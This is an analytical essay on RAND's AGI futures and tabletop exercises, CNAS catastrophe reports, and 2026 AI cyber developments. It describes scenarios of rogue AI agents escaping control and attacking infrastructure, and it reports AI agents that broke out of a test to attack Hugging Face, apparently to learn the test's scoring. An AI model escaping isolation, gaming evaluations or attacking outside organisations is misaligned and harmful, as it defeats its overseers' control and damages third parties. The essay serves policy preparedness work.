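| The New Renaissance | AGI develops under strict controls and science flourishes | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, loosely |
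| The Corked Bottle | Fear of the risks leads to rules that stop development | The Corked Bottle, with secret development added |
| Governance fails, version A | AGI becomes dominant and the role of humans is unclear | The AGI Coup |
| Governance fails, version B | One country or coalition takes control of AGI | The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage |
| Governance fails, version C | Nonstate actors use AGI and states weaken | The Wild Frontier |

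"Cold War 2" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" have no counterpart among the sketches. Both are about US-China rivalry, which is much more prominent in the final set than in the sketches.

The standard for a good outcome also changed. In the interviews, any one country's control of AGI counted as a failure of governance. In the final set, it counts as a success for the United States if that country is the United States. Pavel and colleagues report that the experts generally disliked framing the outcome as a US win or loss. In response, the researchers added outcomes in which both sides lose power or development halts, but half of the table still depends on which side gains.

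The interviewers asked each expert which sketch was most likely and which was preferable, but Pavel and colleagues published no count of the answers. The experts agreed that the United States led in AI in 2025, and nearly all of them put China second. Almost all worried that society would not be resilient enough for the changes that even a well-aligned AGI would bring.

Many of the experts' other comments suggest doubts about "The New Renaissance". They were skeptical that international rules for AGI would work, given competing national interests and the speed of the technology. Some favored a single multilateral laboratory modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics. Others thought the United States should try to keep a permanent lead along with trusted partners. The experts were also unsure how many developers would be able to build AGI, so they could not settle the first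 of the two questions behind the final table.

### Problems with the grid

Scenario writers often use two axes, but usually in a different way from RAND. *Scenario Building*, a short guide to the technique, explains that the axes are normally the two forces that matter most and are most uncertain, and that writers then work out what each combination would lead to. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, comes closer to this in its study of advanced AI. It places five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, neither of which determines in advance who benefits.

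The second axis of RAND's grid is the outcome itself, so Pavel and colleagues had to choose a result and then find a path to it. This approach may be legitimate, since *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* points out that practitioners interpret the two-axis method in different ways. It is also a good way to make officials consider results they would rather ignore. But it weakens one of the study's main claims. Pavel and colleagues say they designed the futures to show that the degree of centralization is crucial in determining the geopolitical outcome. The grid cannot show this, because all four outcomes appear in both rows. Even if one actor leads, who gains depends on other assumptions, such as whether AGI is cheap, whether it favors attack and whether people can control it.

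Those other assumptions also change several at a time from one future to the next, which makes it hard to see the effect of each. Dewar and colleagues recommend breaking one assumption at a time, partly to keep the work manageable. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, so five assumptions would produce 31 possible worlds, but only five if planners break them separately. Stories in which many things change are more vivid but less useful for deciding which assumption to protect.

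Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not independent. If training AGI became cheaper, more actors could develop it, and the United States would find it harder to dominate. Government decisions such as export controls can also change the number of developers. Some combinations are therefore much easier to reach than others, although each takes up the same space in the table.

Because Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, the table also leaves out less dramatic possibilities, such as one in which AGI spreads slowly and the balance of power hardly changes. They considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally over the rest of the world, but gave it no column of its own, reasoning that such gains usually favor one side. For most other countries, however, that outcome could be among the most important, whichever side came out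 slightly ahead.

Some futures also fit poorly in their assigned rows. "The AGI Coup" is in the row where one actor leads, but it begins with several companies racing. "Authoritarian Advantage" is in the same row, although it describes a Chinese lead in applying AGI and does not establish that China alone can build it.

The column for halted development has the most serious problem. Pavel and colleagues define this outcome as development stopping before AGI exists, so that it "has no impact on geopolitics", but they also mention significant delay when they introduce the axis. "The Corked Bottle" fits only the looser definition, delay, because the United States and China keep working in secret and suspect each other of cheating. In RAND's newsletter, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) leaves this out and describes a future in which "the world halts AGI development by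 multiple actors".

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" fits even less well. It explains why China might risk a war but ends before any attack, and nothing in the story stops anyone from developing AI. None of the eight futures therefore shows a lasting halt. The original "Corked Bottle", which the interviewees saw, did show one. When Pavel and colleagues revised it, they removed the only case that would have let officials examine how governments might enforce such a halt and what they would have to give up.

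## RAND's Day After exercises and the Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's eight futures describe how power might end up distributed, with little detail about officials. In RAND's exercises, players spend two hours acting as officials on the Principals Committee and responding to a crisis involving AI.

The crisis in Robot Insurgency is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and cannot readily be stopped. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the scenario. The players' hardest problem was responding to an attack before they knew who was behind it, or that any AI had escaped, because each suspect called for a different response.

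### How an exercise works

RAND asks each of the 10 to 16 players to represent the interests of their cabinet office without imitating whoever holds it. The crisis is normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the changes described in the briefing, players assume that technology, politics and the known weaknesses of American infrastructure are much as they are today.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence and public reports about the crisis and answers their questions. A facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, which of the options prepared by the players' imaginary staffs would help, and what might follow. In the second turn, the expert returns with news that is usually worse and sometimes merely unexpected. The group advises the president again, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their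 earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backward from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

A note-taker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs. Their after-action report lists the judgments ("key issues"), capabilities and plans ("playbooks") that mattered to the players. An entry can come from a player's explicit request or from what the analysts think the discussion implied.

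### From nuclear weapons to AI

RAND developed the method for an Air Force-sponsored study of nuclear proliferation. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. In all, 239 people took part, many in more than one series.

Groups of 6 to 12 played the president's advisers and wrote a decision memo after each of three steps. In "The Day Of", they faced a critical change in the nuclear status quo. In "The Day After", someone had used a nuclear weapon. In "The Day Before", they went back months or years and considered which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less harmful. The AGI exercises still have a two-stage crisis, but only some groups now do the third step. This is a pity, because "The Day Before" is the step closest to the position of real officials,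 who still have time to prepare.

Millot and colleagues considered and rejected several other methods. A review of published work would have covered only the few people in Washington who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They could not draw a random sample for a questionnaire, and they worried that percentages would look more precise than they were. In a two-sided game, one team would have played the United States and another a new nuclear power, but each game might have developed differently, making the teams' strategies hard to compare.

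The later exercises share the main drawback of that last choice, which is that nobody plays the other side. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted China's help against the AI agents, but no player had to decide for China whether to give it.

Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, applied the method to attacks on computer networks. Between January and June 1995 they ran six evolving versions of a scenario about a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia, in which networks inside the United States could be as vulnerable as those near the fighting. They concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. Players broadly agreed that shutting down an entire infrastructure would be a poor defense, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. Thirty years later, the players in Robot Insurgency also had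 trouble identifying the attacker and had similar doubts about shutdowns, but they wanted the government to develop the ability to carry out selective ones.

RAND has repeated the AGI exercises far more often than these early ones. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the year to October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the runs averaged 13 or 14 players. By mid-2026 the number of runs had reached the hundreds, but RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* does not break them down by scenario.

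### An attack with no known author

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players learn that someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. The government is considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that may be involved. Smith and colleagues set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the exercises instead of the usual 12 to 18 months.

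In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

During the first turn, the players' advice depended on which suspect they believed was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role of China |
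|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilize to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. Chinese leaders watching American forces mobilize near Taiwan would have little reason to open their networks to American investigators. If the United States treated China as a partner and China turned out to be the attacker, the United States might lose its chance to protect Taiwan. Wrongly blaming terrorists would do less harm, since a coalition against them could probably turn to a rogue agent easily.

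Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a rogue agent can keep spreading in the meantime. The players also feared further attacks, and not knowing whether more were coming pushed them toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures at the point when they knew least about whom to act against.

The suspects in the table can also overlap. A Chinese laboratory might build an agent that then escapes, or a government might release one deliberately and lose control of it. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to be able to identify an agent's origin or owner and tell whether an attack was intentional. An agent's code might show that it came from China, but the choice between mobilizing against China and working with it would depend mostly on whether anyone in China had ordered the attack.

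### Measures that did not depend on the culprit

The players called some measures "no-regret" responses because they seemed sensible whoever had carried out the attack. They would strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military systems, especially those that commanders use to communicate and give orders. They would also isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

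The term "no-regret" is generous for some of these measures. Isolating a data center cuts off every business and public service that relies on it, and the players said they didn't know how their emergency measures would affect the wider economy. Better cyberdefenses would help against any attacker, but the government could do little to improve them in the week between the two turns. The term best fits measures that officials can take before a crisis.

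The players also found that they didn't know enough to carry out a selective shutdown. In every run they questioned whether the government could disconnect large numbers of computer-controlled machines, or even knew which ones were in use. The companies that make and operate the machines, some of them foreign, would have to help. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a command to stop. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights risks of such switches. When the players needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, though they wanted to know which systems were most at risk.

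In the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other governments. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this coordination, and it wanted a separate, trusted means of communication.

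In every run, players also said it would help to set up a back channel to China in advance for dealing with rogue AI. This is probably the most practical response to the conflict between the first and third rows of the table. Washington could use the channel to ask Beijing about an attack before deciding whether to treat China as the attacker. China might lie, but its answer, and what it was willing to share, would still be evidence.

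Other proposals conflicted. Some players in each run argued that only AI could defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during a cyberattack. This would be hard to do while isolating data centers, which developers need to train and run their models. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that the agents could use, but others warned that civilians might destroy equipment the government needed to end the crisis.

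### How far to trust the findings

Two-thirds of the players, 33 of 50, were analysts from RAND or other organizations. Smith and colleagues give the numbers for each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| RAND or other analysts | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

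The analysts made up 33 of the 39 players in the first three runs, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues report that the debate over who was responsible and the wish for a channel to China came up in every run, including the one with only officials. But they do not report the four discussions separately, so readers cannot see whether officials gave different reasons or disagreed more.

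RAND also looked for players who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. That is reasonable for a two-hour meeting with no preparation, but it means the players were probably more willing than most officials to accept a scenario about rogue AI, and more likely to conclude that the government needs experts like them.

The scenario influenced the answers. It left the attacker unidentified, and players had to decide how to respond to that uncertainty, so attribution was bound to come up. The briefing also said that shutting down digital systems was already under consideration, so the players' interest in shutdowns is unsurprising. Their own reasoning is more informative. They worked out that the responses to different attackers would conflict, and they doubted that the government could carry out a selective shutdown.

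RAND also had no comparison group, such as players given the same attack with the culprit known from the start, or an ordinary cyberattack in which AI was never a suspect. The 1995 exercises are a rough substitute. Their players also worried about attribution, although the scenario was a conflict with Iran that didn't involve AI. Most of the attribution problem is therefore probably common to all serious cyberattacks. AI adds a suspect that may not be under anyone's command, which is why the Robot Insurgency players thought they might need China's help.

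RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so the four runs were not identical. Smith and colleagues propose later versions in which players can identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If similar groups played each version, the results could show which capability would change players' decisions.

Taking part may also change how people see the threat. Molander and colleagues noticed that their players' view of the danger almost always shifted in the same direction during the exercise, as the researchers' own view had. The longer the researchers studied the subject, the more hard problems they found, including some they had no good idea how to start on. The players may have learned more, but spending two hours on an emergency can also make it seem more likely than it is. Exercises without a comparison group cannot separate the two effects.

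RAND answers such criticism by stating that it aims for preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view of the issues and options, and defer judgments about the best policies until RAND has run a scenario enough times. In 1993, Millot and colleagues likewise claimed no statistical relevance for their results, only that they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

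The large number of analysts is not a serious defect for that aim. A single player can notice that the government has no list of which systems to disconnect first, and officials can then check whether that is true. The size and makeup of the group matter more when RAND ranks its findings. Smith and colleagues give priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. These may well be the right priorities, but four discussions and the analysts' reading of the notes are weak grounds for funding them ahead of the others.

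### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, less than a year after RAND published the Robot Insurgency report, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

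OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI itself found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. RAND's exercise allows a similar interval, one week, between its two turns.

The best-known government steps came later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios. Later that month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It resembles the back channel that RAND's players wanted, but the resemblance does not show that the exercises or the intrusion led to it.

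The incident shows that agents can attack an outside organization without anyone having told them to, which makes that part of RAND's premise much easier to accept. It does not show that they could spread through the world's infrastructure and resist removal, the part of the scenario that left players with so few options. The incident was also a much smaller emergency, and investigators could study the agents' messages for clues to their motives, whereas RAND's players faced agents that did not communicate at all.

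The players also expected the government to depend on information from the owners of affected networks, and many thought it would need partnerships with AI companies, which had the expertise. The attribution in July supports this view, since the decisive knowledge belonged to OpenAI, which could examine its own agents and published what it found. Attribution would be much harder for a government if the company kept quiet or was in a rival country.

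The case also reverses the roles in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players practice only the accuser's side. The agents came from an American company and might have broken into a Chinese network instead. Chinese officials would then have had to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack, while American officials tried to persuade them it was an accident.

### Other crises and other countries

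RAND has since used the format for different kinds of emergencies. Robot Insurgency is one of several scenarios about AI and cyberattacks, along with Cyber Surprise, which begins when American intelligence discovers an advanced Chinese AI system. In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants.

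The participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is more plausibly a no-regret option than isolating data centers, because it would also help against a natural epidemic.

Other runs have brought in people from outside government. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from business and civil society as well as former officials. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining programs and unemployment benefits could respond. They also said that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending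 rose. The paper's recommendations include emergency spending powers that lawmakers approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set threshold.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five exercises, interviews and published research to ask what businesses and civil society could do themselves. They suggest that even small companies using AI keep an inventory of where they use it and a way for people to override it in important applications. An inventory would help with one of the problems in Robot Insurgency, where players did not know which systems were in use. Cibralic and colleagues also want insurers, investors and large customers to reward AI developers that manage risks well.

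In Europe, RAND adapted the format to governments with fewer leading AI companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. In a separate project, RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run exercises with serving policymakers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

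In these sessions, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, but the government does have some influence over the company. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The government then loses most of its leverage, because pressuring the first developer no longer keeps the capability from criminals.

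The European officials knew which model the criminals were using, so they spent less effort than the American players on finding a culprit. They argued about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they had to rely on what its developer told them.

Players' requests in RAND's exercises closely follow the problem they are given. Players who don't know who attacked them ask for better attribution, and players facing a pandemic ask for disease surveillance. A request that recurs across different crises is better evidence of a general need, although the exercises all share RAND's methods and staff. One such request is for governments to be able to examine advanced AI systems without relying on the developer's word. Players wanted this in the European sessions and in the games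 about the economy. A similar wish for government expertise came up in Robot Insurgency, though some players there thought the government would have to get it by partnering with the AI companies.

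## Two RAND exercises in which China moves first

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. The wish to check such claims is central to the exercise. Cyber Surprise, another RAND exercise, opens after China has already built a system that threatens American security.

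### What the advice depended on

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players needed to judge whether the technical claims were true. The claim about China is implicit in the 12-month timetable, which makes sense only if AGI is that close or Chinese leaders think it is. The American company states its claim openly, but it has a reason to exaggerate because it is asking for help.

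If the company let them, government experts could test whether the American model meets the threshold. They would still have to decide whether meeting it amounts to AGI, which no test can settle while people define the term differently. When the players hear of the Chinese program, it is only a budget and a deadline, so there may be no model to test. Intelligence officers could still look for signs of the spending, such as large orders for chips.

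Girven writes in summarizing the exercise that China announces the program, but the players learn of it from intelligence reports. The difference would matter to a real adviser because governments sometimes exaggerate public programs to attract talent or impress rivals. A secret decision is less likely to be for show, but American officials could not ask Beijing about it without revealing what they knew.

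Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Officials could share data within weeks, but few new power plants would be ready before the 12 months ran out. A laboratory that holds classified records is also a more attractive target for spies. If the American company really has built AGI, it would need money and electricity to run the system on a large scale rather than to develop it, so the case for public support would be different.

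Players also had to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly, along with what AGI's owner could gain from it in the long term. Their answer affected how seriously they considered options that would help American developers but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Some players wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, but this could be self-defeating because those procedures might include the reviews that check whether the claims are true.

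### Racing China or reaching an understanding

The players disagreed about how to weigh the dangers of AI against the danger of falling behind China. Those who played down threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an entente (an understanding between rivals) that would protect people in the long term.

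The payoff model that Abraham and colleagues use helps explain why better intelligence might not end this disagreement. Players who agree on every probability can still give the president opposite advice if they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the earlier example, raising a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points was worth 1.2. Suppose that haste also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 points. A player who counts the catastrophe as a loss of 50 puts the added danger at 0.02 × 50, or 1, which is less than 1.2, and favors speeding up. A player who counts it as a loss of 100 puts the danger at 2 and opposes speeding up.

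Intelligence could still change some minds. If the Chinese program turned out to be mostly talk, the United States would probably be first anyway, and speeding up would add less to its chances. If speeding up raised those chances by only 10 points, the gain would fall to 0.6, and both players would advise against it.

An entente would also need China's agreement, which would be harder to get because Washington would be asking Chinese leaders to hold back while an American company claimed it already had AGI. Chinese leaders might reasonably demand to inspect the system first, which would expose the technology that other players were trying to keep from China.

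Some of the players' requests would help a president whether the goal was to race China or to reach an agreement with it. Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to the six runs, along with agreed ways for the government to work with leading AI laboratories. Checking that China was keeping an agreement would take expertise similar to that needed in a race to judge whether the company's system works.

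### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran six sessions of Cyber Surprise in 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The participants were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials. In the scenario, as described in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. The United States then begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks because China is repairing the weaknesses in them at unprecedented speed.

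Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Disruptions also cripple Taiwan's networks just before a major typhoon, which threatens communications and semiconductor production. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its involvement. The attacker could be the Chinese state, an AI system that its operators no longer control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion. RAND evidently takes the possibility of an uncontrolled system seriously, since its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* includes Cyber Surprise among the five.

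Washington could hardly object in public to China repairing its own networks, because that is a defensive act. But a system that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, and the repairs make it harder for American officials to see what China intends. The players lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO. They also didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed, which the government could find out much more easily by asking its own companies.

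Many players nevertheless favored aggressive countermeasures. They argued for sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which could justify risking retaliation.

Invented numbers can illustrate their reasoning. If the United States has ten ways into Chinese networks and China closes 30 percent of the remaining ones each week, about three are left after three weeks. The United States would therefore lose about two-thirds of its access if it took that long to identify the attacker. But using the access can also destroy it, because an operation may show Chinese defenders where the intruders came in. Sabotage might not work for long either, since China could keep copies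 of the software. If LING MAO had escaped its operators, an attack on China could also weaken the people best placed to stop LING MAO.

The scenario also creates a dilemma over disclosure. If American agencies know of a flaw in software that both countries use and tell the manufacturer, American banks and telephone companies can install a repair, but so can Chinese users, which closes another way into China. Agencies could once hope that nobody else would find the flaw soon. A system like LING MAO might find it quickly, so secrecy protects access that may not last and leaves American companies exposed. This strengthens the case for disclosure, at least for software that American infrastructure relies on, whereas in the "use-it-or-lose-it" argument the same shrinking access is a reason to attack. Warning companies and allies about LING MAO itself would be harder, because the warning might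 reveal to China how Washington had found out.

The players' boldness is weak evidence of what an actual Principals Committee would do, since they did not have to live with China's response. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND has since designed to study the problem more directly. The researchers want to know when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how their beliefs about the timeline affect the risks they will take.

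The feared lasting shift in power would also exceed anything in the record of cyber conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He argues that the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI would ease, but that AI will not change all the limits equally. A country with something like LING MAO might therefore find many more flaws and still struggle to turn them into lasting political gains.

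RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China opens with a political move, exploiting American grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify the attacker and to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to respond. They also concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, so retaliating against China would leave much of the problem unsolved.

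### Questions to ask before choosing a response

Players in Cyber Surprise repeatedly called for plans to protect infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies. Four months before the exercise's results appeared, RAND published a more general planning aid, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025). It provides guiding questions for officials dealing with AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

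Hodgson and colleagues' approach is useful whichever country leads, because they accept that nobody knows exactly what these systems will be able to do or when, and they advise officials to expect malicious actors to use them. Those actors could include criminals like those in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe.

It also covers more kinds of response than those that stood out in Cyber Surprise. Sabotage, exploiting access and stealing a model are all jobs for the military or intelligence services. An official working through every category would have to consider measures such as criminal charges, financial sanctions or a call to Beijing. Some of these are slow, but if the government had blamed the wrong party, it could reverse most of them more easily than a cyberattack.

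Questions alone don't settle who may order a company to disconnect its network, or how quickly, as a plan would need to. Hodgson and colleagues recommend more war games, more AI expertise and access within government, stronger infrastructure and responsible use of AI in cyberdefense. Using AI for defense is the most direct answer to LING MAO, since the United States could repair its own networks in the same way, and it would be much less likely than sabotage to start a conflict.

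### The American lead in 2026

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about a month after RAND published the Cyber Surprise results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It also succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the network attack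 in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Completing Cooling Tower at all is stronger evidence of progress.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt is independent and has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, but the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the further qualification that the institute had explicitly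 directed the model to attack and given it network access. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is now too capable for such simple settings and that tests need active defenders, even though these cost more and make results depend on the defenders' skill.

The pace of improvement also surprised the institute. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although this may have been a one-time jump.

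These results make a sudden Chinese lead look less likely, but they cannot rule one out, because a secret system like LING MAO would not appear in published tests. ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game*, an automated summary of news coverage, puts China's cyber capabilities three to five months behind those of the United States. This is a weak source for an important number, but if the number is roughly right and capabilities double every 4.7 months, Chinese systems could handle tasks about half to two-thirds as long as the best American ones. When a new American model came out, defenders would then have three to five months to repair the flaws it can find before Chinese hackers had a similar tool.

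The war game, held for American lawmakers in July 2026, had a more modest premise than Cyber Surprise. Defense One (2026) describes Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan, a few of which used AI to exploit stolen credentials, interfere with logistics or spread misinformation. The lawmakers had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. The scenario requires only that Chinese hackers have useful AI, so it would be a sensible rehearsal even if China were several months behind.

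RAND offered its exercises as preparation, so the American lead does not make them failed forecasts. However, the players had practiced decisions for a different situation. In Cyber Surprise, they reacted to a foreign system that they could not examine. In April 2026, the new system belonged to an American company that considered it too powerful for general release, so Washington had more reason to ask who should have access to it and which networks to repair first.

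The second turn of Two Moonshots is closer to this situation, because an American company claims the breakthrough. RAND's Jim Mitre had described an even closer case, quoted in the Washington Times (2025), when he asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. He thought such a model could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, and wrote that RAND was planning for this scenario.

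Chinese officials may now have more use for Cyber Surprise than American ones. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he put threats to political security first among his six warnings about AI. But his government faces much the same problem as RAND's players did, because a rival has tools that can quickly find flaws in its networks. The American players' responses included sabotage and theft. Chinese officials might reason differently, but Anthropic and OpenAI would be wise to protect their models against both.

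## CNAS on AI catastrophes and superpower rivalry

RAND's players responded to crises that researchers had written for them. In three reports published between June 2024 and August 2026, CNAS instead based its advice to the government on evidence and stated assumptions. The 2024 report covers which AI disasters officials should worry about, the 2025 report covers what Washington should have ready before one happens, and the 2026 report covers how AGI would change the balance of power between the United States and China.

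This change is partly due to the reports having different authors. Caleb Withers, of CNAS's technology program, worked on the 2024 and 2025 reports. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the 2026 report, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program and served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports can differ, as they do to some extent on China.

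### Catastrophes short of extinction

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, begins by noting that people were using "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Drexel and Withers feared that officials would overlook dangers that lay between AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions, and the disputed possibility of human extinction.

The CNAS paper ranks crises by how well governments can respond. Local authorities handle emergencies, and regional authorities handle disasters. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of the state, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

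On this scale, the category depends on the government as well as the event. The same power grid failure could be a disaster in a country with spare equipment and practiced repair crews, and a catastrophe in one without them. Preparation can therefore move an event down the scale. However, nobody can be sure where an event belongs until they have seen the response.

The catastrophes Drexel and Withers describe include AI speeding up the production of biological weapons, AI trading setting off a financial meltdown, and AI in military command systems causing an accidental exchange of fire. The US government already plans for dangers of all three kinds, so security officials can take them seriously without accepting any claims about AGI. Drexel and Withers add that AI can weaken a state's ability to cope with a crisis by degrading the information the public relies on.

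They sort the hazards by four dimensions of AI safety.

| Dimension | What can go wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | AI makes dangerous things possible or easier | Abilities that developers did not expect or have not yet found |
| Technical safety | The system fails or pursues the wrong goal | Loss of control; meeting the letter of an instruction but not its purpose |
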